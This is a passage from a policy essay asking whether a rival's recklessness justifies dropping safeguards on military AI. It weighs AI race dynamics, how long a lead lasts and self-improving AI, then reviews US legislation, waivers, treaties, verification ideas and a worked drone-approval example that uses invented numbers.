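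The worked example supports the point about exploitation. At an accident risk of 8 per cent, matching the rival is rational only if the extra loss from being left behind is more than 6. An army that cut that loss from 10 to 5, perhaps by getting better at jamming its rival's drones, would no longer have a reason to match its rival, even if it knew nothing about the rival's rules.

AI often makes it harder to tell defence from attack. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's, whereas a laser that protects a base from drones is easier to recognise as defensive. Official language can add to the uncertainty, since a foreign general who reads "Speed wins" in Hegseth's memo may reasonably prepare for the worst.

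Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of an AI race can create one, because each country treats the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. They also warn that if one country seemed close to a weapon that could disable its rival's defences, the rival might attack first. Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it increases the risk of war between great powers.

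Supporters of racing reply that China will race whatever the United States does. In an early 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz found little evidence that China was seeking world domination through AI, and warned that a crash American programme might provoke a Chinese one. That evidence is almost two years old, and Chinese plans may have changed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, also argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a government that treats its rival's choice as fixed will underestimate the risks of racing.

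### How long does a lead last?

The models treat winning as a single event. If rivals catch up within months, the prize is worth less and justifies less risk. In the original example, if the prize falls from 100 to 40, dropping the constraint stops being worthwhile at an accident risk of 2 per cent rather than 5 per cent.

Arbel and Tokson argue that an AI race has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too quickly for anyone to stay far ahead. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. OpenAI revealed little about its methods, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked. China's DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

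Competitors can also train a model on another model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Spies may steal what companies don't publish or sell.

The four months between the releases of o1 and R1 understate OpenAI's head start, since the company had presumably been working on o1 for some time before releasing it. Information about a secret military model would also reach rivals more slowly than information about a commercial one, because they could not open an account and query it.

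Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades. Their examples are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the finest circuits. Both depend on huge investment and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, products and researchers who change jobs. But AI companies need advanced chips, so an American lead in computing power could outlast a lead in models.

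Abiri measures the gap with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. On the MMLU test, the gap fell from 17.5 to 0.3 percentage points during 2024. Matching a model also costs less than building it first. According to Abiri, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later.

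These figures are old by AI standards and may understate the gap. When two models approach full marks on a test, their scores converge even if one is much better at harder work. A small difference in score can also represent several months of development. In December 2026 the best Chinese open models were still some months behind the strongest American ones. The evidence suggests that the United States has kept its lead but has not made it a lasting one.

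Even a lasting lead may not be decisive. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander says he thinks AI is usually more like the stealth bomber than the first nuclear weapons. When the United States had stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only somewhat worse, whereas they had nothing comparable to its first nuclear weapons. Mateusz adds that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. Alexander accepts that a modest lead could still decide a badly timed war.

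### If AI improves AI

The best reply is that AI may soon speed up its own development. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who wrote in 2024 that being "months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He expected any arms-control agreement to be very unstable because the parties would be tempted to break out of it.

The strength of this reply depends on how much AI improves during the lead. Suppose a country is six months ahead and its AI doubles in ability, by some measure, every six months. Its AI is then twice as capable as its rival's. If self-improvement cut the doubling time to a week, ability would double 26 times in those six months, and the leader's AI would be about 67 million times as capable. Nobody knows whether ability can grow that fast, but if it can, a lead would not need to last long.

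Arbel and Tokson doubt that the first country with self-improving AI could keep its rivals from catching up. Technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and AI models have needed ever larger increases in computing power for each further improvement. They expect chips, factories and electricity to become the bottlenecks, so a rival could catch up once its own AI began to improve itself. They overstate China's advantage in electricity when they say it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. It added roughly 430 gigawatts, about a third of the American total. Their argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on that figure, since even a brilliant AI researcher would have to wait for new power stations to be built.

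If they are wrong about diminishing returns, both the prize and the danger are much larger than in the example. Alexander argues that an AI that improved enormously overnight would leave its developers no time to find and fix faults between versions. If the prize were worth 1,000 instead of 100, dropping the constraint would be rational up to an accident risk of 50 per cent. If the accident were also ten times as bad, the threshold would be 5 per cent again.

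Alexander does see a reason to want one side to win such a race if that side knows how to align its AI and the other doesn't. A careful developer could then be right to hurry by buying more chips or hiring more people. But if it hurried by abandoning the work that made its AI safer, it would lose the advantage that made its victory preferable.

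## How policy can respond

A government facing a reckless rival usually has options between keeping a constraint unchanged and dropping it. The United States already has laws or policies for most of them, though some of the most important are still drafts.

### Narrow the constraint

When an army needs a model to explain terrorist tactics to bomb disposal instructors, the supplier doesn't have to give everybody the same model. It can train a separate version, run it only on government networks and relax only the refusals that hinder the instructors' work. FitzGerald et al. and Johns et al. both favour something like this, though they disagree about how many refusals should remain.

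The Pentagon is supposed to be building a process that it could use to approve less constrained AI for particular uses. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reviews the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The 2026 act tells a Pentagon team to set up procedures for staff to propose uses of AI models and for officials to approve them, with checks that depend on the risk. An approval could name the users, the subject and which of the model's refusals to relax. But the team has until June 2027 to finish its framework. The act also requires assessments only of systems that at least 500 people use in a year, so a model that a dozen officers use to plan air strikes might not be assessed.

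Exemptions also tend to grow, as the one for defensive weapons in the Pentagon's directive did in 2023. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would widen that exemption further by dropping the condition that the defence be "local", which would apparently allow a supervised missile shield in orbit to qualify.

The same bill's testing requirements cover only systems subject to its general policy, so they seem not to apply to weapons exempt from that policy. The Pentagon's directive would still require tests, but the omission is odd because the Patriot batteries that killed three allied airmen in 2003 were roughly this kind of weapon.

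Still, each of these exemptions covers only weapons that fire at equipment while an operator supervises. Officials and senators also published the changes, so opponents could object to them. Without an exemption for drone swarms, commanders would have had a good reason to oppose the whole directive.

### Give exceptions an end date

When the Pentagon waives the review in Directive 3000.09, it now has 30 days to notify the defence committees in Congress. The notice comes after the waiver, so it doesn't delay anyone in combat. Under Section 1061 of the 2026 act, as Basumallik and colleagues describe it, the notice must be in writing and unclassified, though secret details can go in an annex. It must include the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon.

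Section 1061 does not limit how long a waiver can last, so an official could grant one "until the end of the conflict". NSPM-11 has a better rule, which limits its supplier exceptions to a year. The Coons-Reed bill would make approvals of autonomous weapons lapse after three years, so a drone approved in 2027 would need approval again in 2030. The bill's clause on legal reviews is much weaker, because it would let an under secretary "temporarily" waive an updated review for more than a year, with no maximum.

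An exception with an end date can still last indefinitely if it keeps being renewed. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades. Renewal would be a stronger check if it required new evidence and the approval of an official who had not granted the original exception. A unit that got a waiver because of jamming should have to show that the enemy is still jamming its drones, and report how often it used the waiver and what it hit by mistake.

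### Put the limits in law

Anthropic tried to limit military uses of AI by contract, and the Pentagon replaced the company. Congress could set limits that apply no matter which company wins the contract. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Coons, 2026) presents the Coons-Reed bill partly as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards.

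In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of that bill into its draft of the 2027 NDAA. The Republican majority accepted the language in the committee's starting text. The committee also used parts of the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, introduced by Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat. The Arms Control Association and Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) are the sources for the main provisions below.

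| Subject | Senate committee's text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Personnel must "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" | Makes the directive's standard law |
| Responsibility | Commanders and operators must be able to "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" | Requires supervision, a way to stop an attack, fail-safes and records of how the weapon chose its targets |
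| Lethal force | None "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" | Makes a breach illegal, but leaves "appropriate" open to argument |
| Nuclear weapons | No AI in any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Still allows AI to help choose nuclear targets |
| Surveillance | No use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States | Less specific than rival Democratic bills |
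| Accidents | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Gives testers a shared record to learn from |

None of this is law yet. MeriTalk reported that the Senate committee approved its draft 18 to 9 and the House Armed Services Committee approved a separate one 44 to 12. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*, the House version would require the Pentagon to update its policies on AI and autonomous weapons. In July, Don Beyer, a House Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026*, a stand-alone bill that would require "appropriate levels of human command responsibility".

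The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, a House draft dated 8 December, appears to be the compromise between the House and Senate. Both chambers still had to pass it, and what Congress enacts may differ from the Senate committee's text.

In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), the Center for American Progress urged Congress in October to include strong protections. Rocco, in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, welcomed the Senate's language on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the drafting matters at least as much as the principle, and the original Coons-Reed bill has surprising weaknesses.

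The bill's ban on surveillance without a warrant excludes activities that follow "applicable provisions of law". Anthropic worried that existing law allows too much, for example by letting agencies buy location data, and the ban would probably not stop such purchases. The bill also sorts weapons into two levels by how dangerous a failure would be, but leaves the Pentagon to work out what human judgement each level requires.

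The bill would also change who reviews autonomous weapons. Three officials must now approve each weapon, but the bill would give that job to the under secretary for research and engineering, who would have to consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs only before fielding. The current under secretary, Emil Michael, negotiated against Anthropic's limits. The Arms Control Association describes the committee's version as writing the existing review into law, so the senators may have kept all three officials.

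Supporters of faster adoption can fairly object that a statute written in 2026 may be wrong about the weapons of 2028. Congress can correct mistakes in the NDAA it passes every year. The sponsors also planned for AI to improve. The requirements for oversight and manual override would apply "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

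That threshold in the bill is an exemption for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. After a full review, the defence secretary would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable for its intended use than approved alternatives under continuous human supervision. He would then notify the defence committees, and the exemption would apply if none objected within 30 days.

This test is sensible because it compares the machine with people doing the same job. The committees' veto, however, is legally doubtful. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that one chamber of Congress cannot overturn an executive decision by itself, so a president could probably ignore an objection from a single committee.

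### Have someone else check the claim

Officials who say a rival has no constraints often want to buy the weapons that such constraints would restrict. The Air Force had a similar interest in the missile gap.

Congress has asked the Pentagon to assess adversaries' AI, including their doctrine, by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues explain that the job falls to a new AI Futures Steering Committee, made up largely of senior officials from the armed services and the offices that develop weapons. These officials have expertise but also budgets to defend. The committee has no staff or money of its own, and by the end of June there was no public sign that it had met.

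Bringing in outsiders is not enough, as an experiment in 1976 showed. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts examine the same intelligence on the Soviet Union as the agency's analysts. The best-known panel, usually called Team B, studied Soviet strategic aims under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The panel acknowledged in its report that the organisers had deliberately picked people who took a darker view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

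Team B had one fair complaint, that CIA analysts tended to assume Soviet planners thought about nuclear war as Americans did. But it overestimated the threat. It suggested that the Soviets might build 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also found no evidence that the Soviets could detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested they might have deployed such a system anyway.

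Team B was independent of the CIA, but its members already favored the view they were assessing. A better panel would include people who expected different answers. Before seeing the intelligence, each member would write down what evidence would change their mind. Afterwards, each would estimate the probability of something that could be checked later, such as whether Chinese units are allowed to attack people with drones without an operator's approval.

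People with no stake may also lack access to classified information or knowledge of drones. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has cleared staff and doesn't buy weapons, so it could run the panel and borrow technical experts. The government doesn't need a panel for some claims. For example, when CAISI tested Chinese models, it published results that other researchers could try to reproduce with the same models.

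### Seek limits that bind both sides

The main forum for a treaty on autonomous weapons is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which already restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. At their review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2028.

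*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries weakened a proposal to negotiate such rules over a week of talks. By Thursday, delegates had put brackets around its main parts and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, they were discussing an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions" but might not be binding. Russia still refused, and by half past three both "prohibitions and restrictions" and "negotiate" were gone from the text.

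The UN conference on autonomous weapons agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and countries will have to settle its legal status later. Løvold sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

Premise 4 requires that nobody can make the constraint reciprocal. With Russia, that looks true for now. But an American official who cites the lack of a treaty should acknowledge that the United States helped prevent one. The official could reply that Russia would have cheated. That prediction might be right, but the failure in Geneva doesn't prove it.

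Supporters could negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with landmines in the 1990s after CCW talks produced only modest limits. They would probably get a stronger text without Russia, China or the United States. The text might still influence what other countries build and sell, but it would do little to reassure an American commander.

The United States and China have made more progress directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House expected a new forum, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November. According to Reuters, after Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen on human involvement,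 Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect that understanding. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because neither gains much from a war that starts by mistake. But it depends on someone answering, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

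### What could inspectors check?

The promises that sound most reassuring are often the hardest to verify.

| Promise | What the other side could see |
|---|---|
| AI will not decide to launch nuclear weapons, as Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 | Almost nothing without access to secret command systems |
| An operator approves every drone strike | Very little, unless armies keep records they are willing to show |
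| Armed drones stay an agreed distance from the other side's ships | Most violations, by radar and camera |
| Each side reports serious AI accidents | Whether a report follows an accident it has detected itself |
| Neither side trains models above a certain size | Large data centres and their power supply, but not what they are computing |

Rules about where weapons go are easier to check than rules about their software. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Each navy could see what the other's ships did, and officers met every year to discuss complaints. A similar agreement on drones would mean fewer occasions when a software error could start a fight between the countries that signed it, though it would not settle who decides to fire.

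Inspectors could also partly check whether a human approved an attack. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep sealed records of their attacks. After each strike, an army would store the video, the operator's command and the time in a file. It would then compute a short code from the file, called a hash, and send only the code to inspectors. If anyone later changed even one second of the video, the code would no longer match. When a rival complained about a strike, the army could show inspectors the file and let them recalculate the code.

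This would reveal little about other operations, so armies might accept it. But an army could still fly some drones without recorders, or have an operator approve every target without looking. The system would work best for strikes the rival already knew about. The Senate committee's text would require American weapons to record how they chose targets, so the United States might soon produce much of the necessary information anyway.

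### Make up the cost some other way

If testing delays a drone, the army can try to test faster. The House Armed Services Committee proposed regional hubs to make testing more efficient and a central list of places that could test weapons, including universities and companies. Suppose a drone waits four months for a test range and then spends two months there. If another range were free immediately, the delay would fall from six months to two, and the drone would still face the same tests.

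The House draft of 8 December includes sections on these hubs and on an alternative path for testing some weapons. The Senate committee wants to give the Pentagon's operational test office more work, but according to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Officials who complain about slow tests should explain how they would speed them up with fewer testers.

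Protecting models from theft can also offset delay. Basumallik and colleagues describe a provision in the 2026 act that directs the Pentagon to set physical and cyber security standards for its AI contractors, and to weigh the benefits against slower development. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its rivals. Theft would cut its lead to two months, and good security would prevent the theft but slow the company by one month. If the chance of theft is above 25 per cent, the expected lead without security is less than five months, so the security is worth having and the constraint helps the company stay ahead.

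Export controls work by slowing the rival. Bessent told CNBC that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. In mid-November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, Reuters reported. The controls encourage China to make its own chips, although Bessent thought it was probably many years behind.

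Policymakers first need to find out whether a constraint uses up computing power, months of testing, operators' time or something else, because the remedy depends on which it is. For example, more chips won't help a drone that has lost its radio link.

### Limits bind only those who obey them

Sceptics of all these measures say that limits restrain only those who obey them. A democracy with courts, journalists and an opposition will mostly follow its own rules, while a dictatorship can sign the same rules and break them in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention. On this view, a treaty can make matters worse by persuading the honest side to relax.

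The argument about adversaries is a strong objection to a treaty that nobody can verify and that a rival would gain by breaking. It is a much weaker objection to narrowing a constraint, giving it an expiry date, checking intelligence or testing weapons faster, because these measures don't depend on cooperation from rivals such as China and Russia.

Domestic law is more complicated. A law against mass surveillance protects Americans from their own government, and it would be no less useful if China cheated. A law that requires weapons to be tested protects American troops from their own weapons. But a law that requires drones to have a human operator could put soldiers at a disadvantage if the enemy had no such rule. Such a law therefore needs an exception that commanders can use in practice, and Congress needs to know when they use it.

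Some agreements with a rival are also workable despite the objection. Ships and radars can detect a drone that crosses an agreed line at sea, and both governments can benefit from a communication channel for incidents without trusting each other. The Shenzhen understanding is too vague to work this way. It is a reasonable basis for further talks, but neither army should change its plans because of it.

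### A drone that attacks people without approval

Suppose an army has a drone that recognises people carrying weapons, and an operator must approve each target. Officials propose dropping this requirement because the enemy's drones reportedly attack without approval. In the United States, the senior officials who review such weapons under Directive 3000.09 could use the five premises of the adversary argument to decide what evidence to ask for.

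Analysts should start by finding out whether the enemy lets its drones choose people as targets. Captured orders, interviews with prisoners or software from an intact drone would be much better evidence than wreckage. Analysts could also look for strikes on people who came into view only after jamming had cut the drone's radio link, provided the drone had no fibre-optic cable through which an operator could still control it. The evidence has to concern attacks on people, since an enemy might let drones choose tanks but not soldiers.

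To find the cost of approval, the army should fly the drone with and without it under realistic jamming. The trial should include at least one alternative. Imagine that it produced these results from 100 flights of each kind:

| Procedure | Correct targets hit |
|---|---|
| Operator approves the attack just before impact | 30 |
| Operator picks the target earlier, and software follows it if the link fails | 50 |
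| Drone picks its own target | 55 |

The middle row shows that the army could recover 20 of the 25 hits separating the first and last rows while a person still chose every target. Comparing only the first and last rows would therefore overstate how many hits are lost to human control. The argument for removing approval would then be the other five hits, plus whatever the army saved by using fewer operators.

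Whether five more hits would affect the outcome of the war depends on what the army is short of. Letting drones choose targets could multiply its attacks if it has plenty of drones but too few crews, but won't put more drones in the air if trained crews are already waiting for them. Planners should report how many drones and trained crews the army has, along with the results of an exercise in which the same units fought with and without the approval rule. A list of engagements the army lost while waiting for approval would be even more useful.

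The proposal's supporters should then explain why a smaller change would not be enough. Alternatives include letting the drone choose vehicles but not people, training more operators, using fibre-optic cables, or having an operator approve one specific group of soldiers at a time. Supporters should test each alternative or at least explain why they skipped it. If the enemy is Russia, they can cite the talks in Geneva as evidence that a reciprocal limit is not available at present. If it is China, they should explain what American diplomats have asked for and how China answered.

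The danger of removing approval depends heavily on where the drone flies. Suppose it correctly marks 95 per cent of enemy fighters as targets and wrongly marks 2 per cent of civilians. That sounds accurate, but the results vary enormously:

| Place | Fighters | Civilians | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Civilians as a share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned front line | 200 | 5 | 190 | 0.1 | 0.05% |
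| Village | 50 | 450 | 47.5 | 9 | 16% |
| Town | 20 | 5,000 | 19 | 100 | 84% |

The reviewers need more than a single accuracy figure from a test range. They need error rates for the kind of place where the army will use the drone, including how often it marks friendly troops, wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender as targets. The law protects the wounded and those who surrender, but a drone trained to recognise uniforms and rifles might classify both as fighters.

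They also need the same figures for operators, who make mistakes when they are tired or the picture is blurred. If operators would wrongly approve attacks on eight of the nine civilians in the village, requiring their approval protects only one, and better cameras or training might save more lives than the rule does. If they would approve an attack on only one, removing the operators could kill eight more people.

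On these invented numbers, the reviewers might allow the drone to choose its own targets along the abandoned front line if it reliably spared friendly troops and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The permission should be limited to a named area, last perhaps 60 days, and end sooner if civilians return. It should not extend to the town, even if enemy drones without operators are already attacking people there.
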